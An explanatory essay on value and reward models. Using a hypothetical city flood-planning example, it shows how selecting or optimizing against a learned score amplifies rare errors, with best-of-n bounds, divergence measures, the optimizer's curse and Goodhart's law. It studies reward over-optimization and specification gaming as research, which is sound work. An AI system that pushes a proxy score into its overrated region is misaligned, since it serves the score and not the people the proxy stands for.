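# Using a Value Model to Advise and Using It as an Optimization Target

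## What a value model estimates and how its scores are used

A value model is a learned function that scores an option by how much people would approve of it if they were well informed and had thought carefully. The option might be a chatbot's answer, a line in a budget or a plan for a whole city. People can use the score as advice, to rate or filter options that came from somewhere else, or as an optimization target, which a search, an agent or a training process pushes as high as it can. The same model, with the same measured error rate, can be useful for advice and do great damage as a target. The reasons involve what the score estimates, which options the model's developers tested it on, and where the options come from when someone acts on a score.

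### Approval on reflection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the name "indirect normativity" for the idea behind such models, which is to describe what is good by describing how to find it out. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as an approach to AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems acceptable aims, that specifies values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The designer specifies a procedure, and the values are whatever that procedure would produce. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked out a precise version in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, and claimed only that the resulting goal would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions. The early formal work therefore already treated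 reflective approval as a goal for a machine to pursue, which is the most demanding use of it.

A later essay by Christiano, Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, comes closest to describing the quantity that a value model estimates. It defines the value of an action as how good a person would judge the action to be after an idealized process of reflection. Christiano preferred judging actions to judging whole possible worlds. Worlds are vast, and someone evaluating one might have to think for so long that they became a very different person, whereas actions are "close to home". However, the reflection must be good enough to foresee what the action would lead to. Christiano thought this requirement fairly easy to meet, since the imagined judge needs to be only as wise as the system that relies on the judgment.

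The judgment a person reaches on reflection can depend on how long they reflect. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano suggests asking what rating between 0 and 1 a particular person would give an action if they understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Much longer reflection might change the person's priorities or convince them that the real world is a simulation. The result of a few hours' thought is also far easier to predict. But a few hours may not be enough for a decision whose effects last fifty years, and any choice of period involves a judgment about which kind of thinking to trust.

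In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith questions the view that a person should value whatever an idealized version of that person would value. He finds problems of circularity, indeterminacy and "passivity" in this view, and doubts that idealization can supply a privileged standard of value. Indeterminacy matters most for model developers, because two reasonable ways of idealizing the same person may produce different results. A developer can still choose one procedure and measure how well a model predicts its result, but even a perfect value model wouldn't settle whether that result is good.

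V is the true value of an option, defined as the approval that a specified person or group would give it with full information and enough time to reflect. U is the value model's estimate of V.

### Stand-ins for V

Nobody observes V, because nobody has full information and most options never come before a careful judge. Developers instead train U on records of what people said or chose under ordinary conditions.

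The closest working relatives of value models are reward models, which AI companies train on human choices between chatbot answers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual recipe. Judges see two answers to one prompt and pick the better. The model reads the prompt with one answer and returns a single number, r. The recipe assumes that the probability of a judge preferring answer i to answer j depends only on the gap between their scores:

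$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Two options with equal scores have even odds of being chosen, and a wide gap makes the higher-scoring option almost certain to be chosen. Training adjusts the model to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these odds. The scores therefore have an order but no natural zero. Lambert calls reward models "proxy objectives", and the term would suit value models too.

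Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed training a model to predict human approval from written and filmed records, including news, history, fiction, court records, advice columns, and moral philosophy. People could add to this data by competing to find difficult cases that the model gets wrong. Drexler also pointed out that predicting whether people would approve of an event is a different task from predicting the event. A model of approval can evaluate the consequences that a plan's authors foresee, but it may miss consequences that nobody foresees, and more data doesn't remove this limit.

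People's ratings of AI responses may be a poor stand-in for their considered approval. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used a public dataset in which 1,396 people first reported how much seven qualities of an AI response mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Among responses to the same prompt, length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures of the surveyed qualities were. These are only associations, and a longer answer may simply be better. But a model that learns from such ratings will learn to reward length whether or not people would endorse that on reflection.

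One possible remedy is to simulate the reflection by having language models play well-informed citizens who debate a question. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 640 Korean personas and eight policy questions from national surveys. With the main model, the share of personas choosing a given answer differed from the human share by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. When the human survey showed one group favoring a position more than another, the personas differed in the same direction in 49 of 110 comparisons. The simulated debates changed the personas' positions, but in five of six models the groups ended with nearly the same positions even when the agents could not see one another's arguments.

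Jang and colleagues then built agents from the records of 498 respondents to a 2017 deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors. Such a poll surveys citizens before and after they study a question together. The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions shifted. These results come from language models prompted to play a part, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. For now, simulated deliberation looks like a poor substitute for the verdicts of real panels, though a model trained directly on many such verdicts might do better.

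Stand-ins also limit what a test can reveal. Write R for the stand-in rating of an option. The model's true error then splits in two:

$$U - V = (U - R) + (R - V)$$

A test on held-out ratings measures U − R, the gap between the model's score and the rating, but not R − V, the gap between the rating and the true value. If hurried raters overvalue glossy documents, a model that predicts their ratings perfectly will overvalue those documents too, and the test will show no error.

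### The flood plans

Gdańsk, in Poland, had to choose how to protect itself from floods after extreme rainfall flooded some of its districts in 2016. The campaigner who proposed a citizens' assembly on the matter writes, in a paper on the site of the Australian foundation newDemocracy, that the mayor agreed to be bound by any recommendation that at least 80% of its members supported. According to Participedia, a public database of such exercises, the assembly had 63 members and met three times in November and December of that year. HuffPost's *Civic panel* reports that the members were asked whether large reservoirs were better than a network of ditches, how much the city should help people who had bought no flood insurance, and whether new reservoirs should stand partly full. Gdańsk's reservoirs are also parks where people walk and fish, and the water that makes them pleasant leaves less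 room for stormwater.

The city in the example cannot convene an assembly for every plan, so it uses a value model. V is the share of votes a plan would win from a panel of residents who had heard all the evidence and taken as long as they needed. The real assembly, which meets three times, would be a good stand-in for that panel. U is the model's prediction of V.

The city's analysts tested the model on plans that engineering firms had submitted before any firm had seen a score. The base distribution, p, is the distribution of plans that firms submit without any influence from U. The selected distribution, q, is the distribution of plans that the city acts on after using the scores. If the city picked a submitted plan at random, q would equal p, but any use of the scores in choosing makes q differ from p.

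An overrated plan has a high U and a low V. An example might be a handsome lakeside park around a reservoir that stays nearly full. U is high because the plan resembles ones that residents have liked before, and V is low because an informed panel would notice that the reservoir can't hold the runoff from a storm. In the base distribution, one plan in 1,000 is overrated. We assume that this 0.1% is the true rate, judged against V itself, so careless testing can't explain any later failures.

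### Six uses of the same score

The mildest use is to report a score to a person. An official enters one plan that a firm has written, reads U, and weighs it alongside the cost estimate and the hydrologist's opinion before deciding. Drexler's condition for such advice is that the adviser, human or machine, aim for the best result assuming the client accepts. An adviser that instead aims to bring about a result has reason to make its advice persuasive, even by understating the costs and risks. The condition removes that reason, because the expected value of an outcome given an action does not depend on how likely the action is. Drexler added that competition could undo this protection, because the most seductive systems may win if developers depend on demand for their systems' advice.

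A filter lets through every plan whose U reaches a cut-off that the city sets. The firms still write the plans, and officials choose among the plans that pass by other criteria. Drexler similarly suggested that models of approval could place common-sense constraints on the plans of AI agents. Scores learned from pairwise choices have no natural zero, so a cut-off such as 0.8 is meaningless until someone has checked it against plans with known verdicts.

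Ranking avoids that difficulty because it depends only on the differences between scores. If five firms each submit a plan, the model scores the plans and the officials receive a list ordered from highest U to lowest. They may pass over the first plan for a reason the model missed. Ranking by U selects more strongly than a lenient filter does, because being listed first gives a plan a real advantage over the second, but the selection is limited to the five plans submitted.

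In best-of-n, a language model drafts n plans, the value model scores them all, and a program, rather than the official, keeps the one with the highest U. The drafting model isn't shown the scores or changed by them, so every draft still comes from the base distribution. The analysts' error rate therefore applies to the drafts as a group, provided that they measured it on drafts from the same source. According to Lambert, AI companies often use related methods in the expensive tiers of their chatbots, which spend extra computation on each answer. A similar method, called rejection sampling, draws 10 to 30 or more answers to each prompt and then trains the drafting model on the best-scoring ones. Only the cost of computing limits n, so a city could request a million drafts and have people read only the one with the highest U.

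A search for the maximum starts with U and a description of everything the city could build, from the volume of each reservoir to the course of each ditch, rather than with a pile of drafts. It generates its own options by repeatedly changing a plan and keeping the changes that raise the score, and it returns the plan with the highest U it can find. It can arrive at plans that no engineer would have drafted. Partial versions of this already exist. Lambert describes models that score each step of a chain of reasoning, so that a program can drop low-scoring branches before they are finished.

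Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the model that drafts the plans. A language model drafts plans, U provides the reward for each, and over thousands of rounds the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring plans more likely. Companies that make chatbots use reward models this way in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert warns that the process is prone to over-optimization, because the reward is at best a proxy for what people want, and that developers have to restrain it.

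Reporting, filtering and ranking are advisory uses as long as the firms write their plans without aiming at the score. Search and reinforcement learning make U an optimization target. Best-of-n is harder to place, because the drafts are written without aiming at a high U, but the final choice is based only on U. Quantilizers and approval-directed agents also fall between the extremes. Quantilizers pick at random from the top-scoring fraction of the base distribution, and approval-directed agents take at each step the action they predict an overseer would rate highest. The general worry about targets is known in economics as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it.

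The value model's parameters are the same in all six uses, and so is the result of the analysts' test, which found that the model overrated one in every 1,000 submitted plans. That 0.1% can be harmless when an official reads the score of a single plan, but it can decide the outcome when a search looks for the highest-scoring plan.

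## Why an error rate changes when options are selected

The analysts' error rate of one plan in 1,000 applies to plans drawn from the base distribution. If another process supplies the plans, the model still gives each plan the same score, but the share of overrated plans can rise or fall. An error rate therefore depends on both the value model and the distribution of options, as a driver's accident rate depends on both the driver and the roads.

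Research on reward models defines error relative to the policy that generates the responses. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model's error as its average squared difference from the true reward over responses that the base language model generates. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) measures a proxy's quality by its correlation with the true reward under a base policy. Responses that the base model almost never produces have almost no weight in either measure.

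### The density-ratio bound

Let B be the set of overrated plans and e their share of the base distribution, so that e is 0.001 in the example. Selection doesn't change which plans belong to B. It only changes how often each plan comes up. Suppose that no plan is more than k times as likely under the selected distribution q as under the base distribution p. Adding up the probabilities of the plans in B gives

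$$q(B) = \sum_{x \in B} q(x) \le \sum_{x \in B} k\,p(x) = k\,e$$

An error with frequency e before selection therefore has a frequency of at most k times e afterwards. This bound holds for any set B, so the city can use it without knowing which plans are overrated or why. The frequency reaches the bound when selection makes every overrated plan k times as likely. Once k times e reaches 1, the bound is uninformative, because no frequency can exceed 100%.

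The size of k depends on the rule that turns scores into choices. A filter that accepts a fraction a of all plans doesn't change the relative odds of the accepted plans, so each becomes 1/a times as likely as before, and k is 1/a. A filter that accepts half of all plans can at most double the frequency of any error, and one that accepts a twentieth can multiply it by at most 20.

For best-of-n, k is at most n. The program can pick a particular plan only if that plan is among the n drafts, and the chance of this is at most n times the chance that a single draft is that plan. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution for the case where no two options share a score. Write F(x) for the probability that a draft scores no higher than plan x, and F⁻(x) for the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner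 scores no higher than x only if all n drafts do, so

$$q(x) = F(x)^n - F^-(x)^n$$

This has a simpler form when scores are continuous. Let u be a plan's rank in the base distribution, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Best-of-n multiplies the plan's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. For best-of-10, the factor is 10 at the top of the ranking, 3.9 at the 90th percentile and 0.02 at the median. An official who always takes the first plan on a ranked list of five is using best-of-5, so the same formulas apply.

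An unrestricted search for the maximum has no finite k when the options form a continuum. A reservoir can have any volume within a range, so the chance that a firm submits exactly the plan the search returns is zero, yet the search returns that plan with certainty. Carey (2019) concludes in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if all a designer knows about the unmeasured part of performance is that it is adequate on average across a set of demonstrations, then any rule that picks a single action from a continuum can perform arbitrarily badly. This includes rules that maximize a weighted sum of the score and the action's resemblance to the demonstrations.

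Even when the number of options is finite, k can be very large. Suppose a plan consists of 40 yes-or-no decisions and firms in effect make each one by tossing a coin. Each plan then has a probability of about one in 1.1 trillion, so a search that always returns the same plan has a k of about 1.1 trillion. That plan may be excellent, but an error rate of 0.1% among submitted plans gives no assurance that it is.

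### The flood plans under selection

How close the city comes to the bound depends on where the overrated plans rank. In the worst case, they outscore all the others. A filter that accepts the better-scoring half of plans then accepts every overrated plan, and their share rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, which is exactly k times e. An official who chooses among the accepted plans on cost or convenience would still pick an overrated one only once in 500 times.

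Best-of-n picks an overrated plan whenever at least one of the n drafts is overrated. Each draft is sound with probability 0.999. If the drafts are independent, all n are sound with probability 0.999ⁿ, and the chance of an overrated pick is

$$1 - 0.999^n$$

How much these picks hurt the city depends on what it would otherwise have got. Suppose the vote shares of sound plans are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the model ranks sound plans perfectly, and overrated plans win no votes.

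| Drafts (n) | Bound (n × 0.1%) | Chance of an overrated pick | Average vote share of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 1% | 1.0% | 90% |
| 31 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 94% |
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 37% |
| 10,000 | no limit | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

The chance of picking an overrated plan stays close to the bound up to about 100 drafts. The average result improves at first, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a very good plan, and peaks at about 31 drafts. At 1,000 drafts, the city does worse than if it had adopted a draft at random, and at 10,000 it almost always adopts a plan that an informed panel would unanimously reject.

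Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Whether or Where?*. They compare two curves that give the average true value of options at each score rank and differ only in the top fraction δ of the ranking. The average true value of a best-of-N pick can then differ between the two cases by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ times the full range of true values. A fault confined to the top 0.1% therefore has little effect until N approaches 1,000. The city would learn very little about best-of-1,000 from a year of good results with best-of-10. Gui and colleagues advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of candidates tested.

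### The same rate with the errors elsewhere

In the flood example, all the errors are in the worst possible place. An error rate of 0.1% could also occur in much milder cases, because it doesn't measure the errors' direction, size or position in the ranking.

Suppose the model never scores a plan too high, but gives a random one in 1,000 sound plans the lowest score. Best-of-n now goes wrong only if the best draft is one of these plans, which has a probability of 0.1% however many drafts there are. When that happens, the program picks the next-best draft that the model has scored correctly. Among 1,000 drafts with evenly spread vote shares, the best and second-best differ by about 0.1 percentage points on average. The expected loss is therefore about 0.0001 percentage points, compared with more than 60 points when the errors were overrated plans at the top.

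Scoring good options too low does serious harm when few options are good. If only one design would protect the city and the model ranks it last, drawing more drafts won't help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar exception in policy-gradient training, a reinforcement learning method that tends to make outputs more likely if they score above the language model's current average. If the reward model wrongly scores an output below the starting average, that output generally won't become more likely, so the error usually does no harm unless the output is the best one available. Scoring a mediocre output too low can even help if the language model often produces it, because training might otherwise get stuck on that output for a long time.

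Shang and colleagues also show that wrong rewards for outputs that are improbable at the start of training have a negligible effect on it. The guarantee covers a limited period, and the initial probability it permits for those outputs shrinks exponentially as the period gets longer. The proofs assume a simple policy, a single prompt and exact gradients, so they describe tendencies in real training but don't give safe limits for it.

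The direction of errors also matters for a judge that only answers yes or no. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives formulas for best-of-n with such a judge. Let c be the share of drafts that are correct, α the share of incorrect drafts that the judge accepts, and β the share of correct drafts that it rejects. As the number of drafts grows, the share of picks that are correct approaches

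$$\frac{c(1-\beta)}{c(1-\beta) + (1-c)\,\alpha}$$

If one draft in 100 is correct and the judge accepts 1% of the incorrect ones, only about half the picks will be correct, even with unlimited drafts. If the judge instead rejects half of the correct drafts but never accepts an incorrect one, practically every pick will be correct with enough drafts. The yes-or-no format prevents the collapse in the flood example because all accepted drafts tie, so the program can't favor the most overrated one.

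Position can matter even when every error is in the dangerous direction. Return to the graded scores and keep one plan in 1,000 overrated, but let the best 5% of plans be sound and score higher than any overrated plan. The overrated plans come immediately below them. The program then picks an overrated plan only if none of the drafts belongs to the best 5% and at least one is overrated:

$$0.95^n - 0.949^n$$

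This chance is 0.6% for best-of-10. It peaks at about 0.75% with around 20 drafts, then falls to 0.06% for best-of-100 and practically zero for best-of-1,000. The rate and kind of error are the same, but drawing more drafts beyond that peak now makes the city safer.

The loss from each bad pick depends on the size of the error. If overrated plans at the top of the ranking were only two percentage points worse than the best sound drafts, best-of-1,000 would still choose one 63% of the time, but the average loss would be just over one point. Most people would accept that loss in return for the model's help.

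### When every score is slightly wrong

Real value models don't divide plans into correctly scored and badly overrated ones. Most scores are off by some amount, and the useful quantity is the average size of the error, |U − V|, among the options that the city acts on. Averaging over q is the same as averaging over p with each option weighted by the ratio q(x)/p(x). A standard inequality, Cauchy–Schwarz, holds that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. Applied to the weights and the errors, it gives

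$$E_q|U - V| \;\le\; \sqrt{E_p\big[(U-V)^2\big]}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{1 + \chi^2(q\,\|\,p)}$$

The first factor is the root-mean-square error on the base distribution, which a test on submitted plans can estimate. The second depends on the chi-squared divergence of q from p, which is the average over p of the squared difference between q(x)/p(x) and 1. This divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows quickly when some options become many times more likely under q than under p. Huang and colleagues use the same inequality, up to a constant, to analyze a more cautious alternative to best-of-n.

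Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The second factor is then at most n/√(2n − 1), which is roughly the square root of n/2. This bound is about 7 for best-of-100 and 22 for best-of-1,000, far below the corresponding values of k.

If the model's root-mean-square error on submitted plans is 5 percentage points, the chi-squared bound limits the average error of a best-of-100 pick to about 35 points. That is a weak guarantee, but multiplying an average error of 5 points by a k of 100, as the density-ratio bound does, would give no guarantee. The density-ratio bound can be tighter when errors are rare and very large. In the table above, the scores of sound plans are exact and those of overrated plans are wrong by about 100 points, so the root-mean-square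 error is about 3.2 points. For best-of-10, the chi-squared bound allows an average error of 7 points and the density-ratio bound only 1 point. The chi-squared bound becomes tighter only beyond about 500 drafts.

Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the true reward of a best-of-N pick can fall below that of any chosen comparison policy. The bound is the sum of two terms. The first shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good draft. The second grows as the square root of the product of N and the mean squared error. They also construct cases in which the shortfall grows at this second rate, up to logarithmic factors, so a tighter proof could not remove the second term. A sensible N is therefore large enough to find good drafts and small enough to avoid the model's worst errors, as with the 31 drafts in the example.

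A better selection rule can improve on best-of-n only up to a point. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any rule that uses samples and scores, there are cases where it falls short of a comparison policy by at least a quarter of √(C·ε²). The term ε² is the mean squared error on the base distribution, and C is one plus a chi-squared divergence that measures how far the comparison policy is from the base distribution. If good options are rare among the drafts, a small average error can prevent any such rule from identifying them.

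### KL divergence and the amount of selection

Research on reward models more often measures the distance between q and p by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = E_q\left[\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the options selected, of the logarithm of the density ratio. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. A filter that accepts a fraction a of plans makes each accepted plan 1/a times as likely, so its KL divergence is log(1/a), or 0.69 nats if it accepts half. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses the KL divergence to measure how much optimization a selection rule has applied.

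For best-of-n with continuous scores, the density ratio at rank u is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and its logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u for the highest of n draws is −1/n. Substituting this gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The KL divergence is 1.4 nats for best-of-10 and 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000. Unless n is small, generating ten times as many drafts adds only about 2.3 nats. According to OpenAI, reaching 10 nats would take around 60,000 drafts.

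Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is in general only an upper bound, although many papers have treated it as always exact. Their counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, one of which scores higher. The better outcome can at most double in probability, however many drafts the program draws, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula's value grows without limit as the number of drafts increases. Mroueh proves that the formula is exact when scores are continuous and no two options share a score, and extends the upper bound to more realistic cases.

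A low KL divergence doesn't rule out a dangerous change. Suppose training leaves a drafting model unchanged 99% of the time but makes it produce one particular plan the other 1%, and firms would submit that plan once in a million times. The KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, less than half that of best-of-2, even though the plan has become about 10,000 times as likely. The chi-squared divergence is about 100. KL divergence uses the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, which shrinks large ratios, whereas chi-squared divergence squares the ratio. This is one reason why Laidlaw and colleagues prefer chi-squared divergence as a penalty in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) similarly warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods, since a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially.

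### Why held-out accuracy can miss the top of the ranking

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons, which are pairs of options not used in its training. Ranking accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the model scores the better option higher. It is an average over the base distribution, so the top 0.1% of options has a weight of 0.1%.

Best-of-n weights the ranking very differently. Gui and colleagues write Q(u) for the average true value of options at score rank u, and express the average true value of a best-of-N pick as

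$$V_N = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

The weight N·uᴺ⁻¹ shifts toward the highest ranks as N grows. At N = 64, nearly half of it lies above the 99th percentile. The formula uses only ranks, so stretching or compressing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect best-of-n. More drafts can lower the average result only if Q falls over some range of ranks. In the flood example, Q climbs almost to 100% and then drops to zero for the top 0.1% of plans.

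A model that ranks pairs of plans more accurately can still be much worse at picking the best of many. One imaginary model ranks every sound plan correctly but puts the overrated 0.1% at the top. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain an overrated plan, so its ranking accuracy is at least 99.8%. A second imaginary model puts the worse half of all plans in random order and ranks everything else correctly. A quarter of random pairs come entirely from the worse half, and it gets half of those wrong, so its accuracy is 87.5%. In best-of-1,000 selection, the first model picks an overrated plan 63% of the time, while the second practically always picks the best plan.

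Actual reward models seem to fail less often under selection than these invented ones. *RewardBench 2 (2025)*, an accuracy benchmark, strongly predicts how well reward models perform in best-of-n. Gui and colleagues found that ranking accuracy predicted failures about as well as their own measure of the top ranks did, and the failures were rare and all in code generation. Real errors probably occur throughout the ranking, so a model that makes few mistakes overall tends to make few at the top. The number of drafts is also modest. Gui and colleagues used 32 responses per prompt, and even in the flood example, best-of-32 picks an overrated plan only about 3% of the time. Ordinary accuracy may be a good enough guide for selection of that strength but a poor one for much stronger selection.

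A small test can also miss rare errors. If the analysts gave a panel 500 randomly chosen plans, the chance that none of them was overrated would be 61%. They would need about 3,000 plans for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The panel could find the problem by reading far fewer plans if it read the ones the city would adopt. The analysts could draw three batches of 1,000 drafts, score them all and give the panel only the three winners. The chance that at least one winner was overrated would also be 95%. This test only covers selection from batches of 1,000, so the city would have to repeat it before moving to batches of 10,000.

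## Selecting for noise: regressional Goodhart

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity usually breaks down when people use it to control events. Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) attributes this breakdown to at least four mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, choosing options with high scores also favors options whose scores are too high. In extremal Goodhart, the highest-scoring options are unlike those for which the score was seen to work. In causal Goodhart, someone raises the score in a way that doesn't advance the goal, like a person who takes up basketball to grow taller. In adversarial Goodhart, people with other aims make bad options score well.

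Later work has developed the types separately. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi show in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that, in causal Goodhart, learning from data without regard to its causal structure can open a gap between the proxy and the true goal. Garrabrant considers regressional Goodhart by far the most benign of the four types and the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the score and the goal differ at all.

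### Noise in the winning score

In the earlier flood example, the model scored most plans perfectly and one in 1,000 disastrously. Suppose instead that every score is off by a random amount, so that U = V + X, where the error X is independent of V. Let V and X both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected true value of a plan with score u is then

$$E[V \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{2}$$

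This follows from symmetry. V and X have the same distribution, so someone who knows only their sum has no reason to expect more of one than of the other. Their expected values are therefore equal, and they add up to u. If V and X are normal with different variances, and V has mean m, the formula becomes

$$E[V \mid U = u] = m + s\,(u - m), \qquad s = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}$$

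The factor s is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between plans.

With equal variances, U has a standard deviation of √2, so the expected top score among n drafts is √2 times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Half of that expected score comes from the draft's true value and half from noise.

| Drafts (n) | Expected U of the pick | Expected V of the pick | Expected V of the best draft |
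|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The gap between U and V widens from 1.77 at 100 drafts to 2.72 at 10,000, but V keeps rising. Suppose plans average 50% of the vote, and V and X each have a standard deviation of five percentage points. On average, the highest-scoring of 100 drafts has a predicted share of 68% and a true share of 59%. With 10,000 drafts, these rise to 77% and 64%. The city gets much less than predicted, but any lower-scoring draft would do worse on average. Garrabrant therefore advises still choosing the highest-scoring draft in this situation.

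The advice holds well beyond the normal case. Gui and colleagues prove that drawing more drafts never lowers the expected V of the pick, whatever the distribution of V, if the error is independent of V and the logarithm of the error's density is concave, as it is for the normal distribution.

Noise still makes the pick worse. The pick's V is only 71% of the best draft's V in every row of the table, because the program often passes over the best draft for one with a more favorable error. This loss is separate from the city's disappointment with the plan it chose. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomized experiments, likewise treats picking the best option and estimating its value as different aims that need different corrections. A more accurate model would reduce both losses, whereas interpreting the same scores better can remove only the disappointment.

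### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this disappointment the optimizer's curse, after the paper *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). The paper's simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero and an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 options, it would average about 2.

The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, because those values then have more influence on which option ranks first. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figure for the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart. At that spacing, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the choice is right 98% of the time.

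High-scoring plans do worse than predicted on average, even when the model is unbiased. An unbiased model gives plans with a true vote share of 60% an average score of 60%, but the city needs to know the average true share of plans that *score* 60%. Under the assumptions above, it is 55%. Middling plans are much more common than excellent ones, so many high scores belong to middling plans that the model overrated by chance.

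Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior distribution, which describes how true values are spread before anyone looks at the estimates, and ranking options by the resulting averages. For normal distributions, this is the formula with s, which shrinks a score of 68% to 59%. If the prior and the error distribution are right, the same correction works whether the plan was the only one considered or came first among 100.

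In practice the analysts may misjudge the size of the error. If they believe it has a standard deviation of 2.5 points when it is really 5, they will use an s of 0.8 instead of 0.5, and they will expect the winner of 10,000 drafts to get 72% of the vote when it will get 64%. They can't detect the mistake from the scores alone, which show only the sum of the variances of real value and error. To separate the two, they need verdicts from panels. If they use hurried ratings instead of careful verdicts, they will count whatever the raters systematically overvalue as real value, and their s will be too high.

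Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explanation of the remedy, raised much the same objection. One could not tell which prior to use. Another argued that the correction only replaces one set of estimates with another that has its own errors. Garrabrant suggests avoiding the prior by choosing with one measure and then evaluating the winner with a second whose errors are independent. The city could have a new panel evaluate the winning plan. A second value model would be cheaper, but it would probably overrate the same plans if its developers trained it on the same ratings.

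### Noisy advice and noisy maximization

Noise of this kind matters little when an official reads the score of one ordinary plan. Across all submitted plans the errors average out, although high scores are still too high and low scores too low. The noise can mislead an official who compares a top score with something the model didn't score. Suppose 62% of a real panel supported the city's existing design. A new plan that scored 68%, the highest of 100 drafts, looks better, but its expected support is 59%. An official who takes the score at face value could also accept too high a cost for the new plan.

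Filtering by a cut-off produces the same optimism, because it is also a form of selection. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep those measured as improvements. If a change does harm of size e and is measured with normal noise of standard deviation e, it will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.53e, so the average measured gain is about half of e, even though the change actually caused a loss of e.

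A maximizer that only has to choose among scored plans can ignore the correction, because shrinking every score toward the same mean by the same factor leaves their order unchanged. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the general point in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the optimizer isn't making bad decisions, but a naive estimate of what they will yield is too high. The correction also doesn't improve the choice. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), on rankings of language models, simulates two models with true success rates of 50% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. Adjusting the winner's score reduces its inflation, but it remains hard to tell which model is better.

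The order is reliable only if the errors are about equally large for every option. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* described ten labeled boxes of gold coins. One label read 50 and was accurate. The other nine were each off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of them read 60. Those nine boxes each held 45 coins, so a person who chose the box with the highest label would have received 45 coins instead of 50.

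The same thing could happen to the city if its model was trained on many ditch networks and few lakeside parks. A ditch plan might score 65% with an error of 2.5 points, and a park 70% with an error of 10. With the prior used above, their expected shares are 62% and 54%. A search that maximizes the raw score will favor the kind of plan that the model scores least reliably. The Bayesian correction changes the decision here, if the analysts know which scores are unreliable.

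### Heavy-tailed errors

The reassuring results so far rely on errors becoming rare quickly as their size grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Incomes and financial losses often roughly follow such distributions.

A score of 10 could come from an excellent plan with a large error (V = 5, X = 5) or an average plan with an enormous error (V = 0, X = 10). If V and X are both standard normal, the first explanation is about 72 billion times as likely as the second. If V is standard normal but the density of X falls as 1/x⁴ at large values, the second is about 17,000 times as likely as the first. In that case, an extreme score is evidence of an extreme error and provides almost no information about the plan's value.

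Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result. Let V and X be independent, let V have a finite mean, and let X have a tail that is heavy in a slightly stronger sense than the one above and sufficiently heavier than that of V. Then

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[V \mid U \ge t] = E[V]$$

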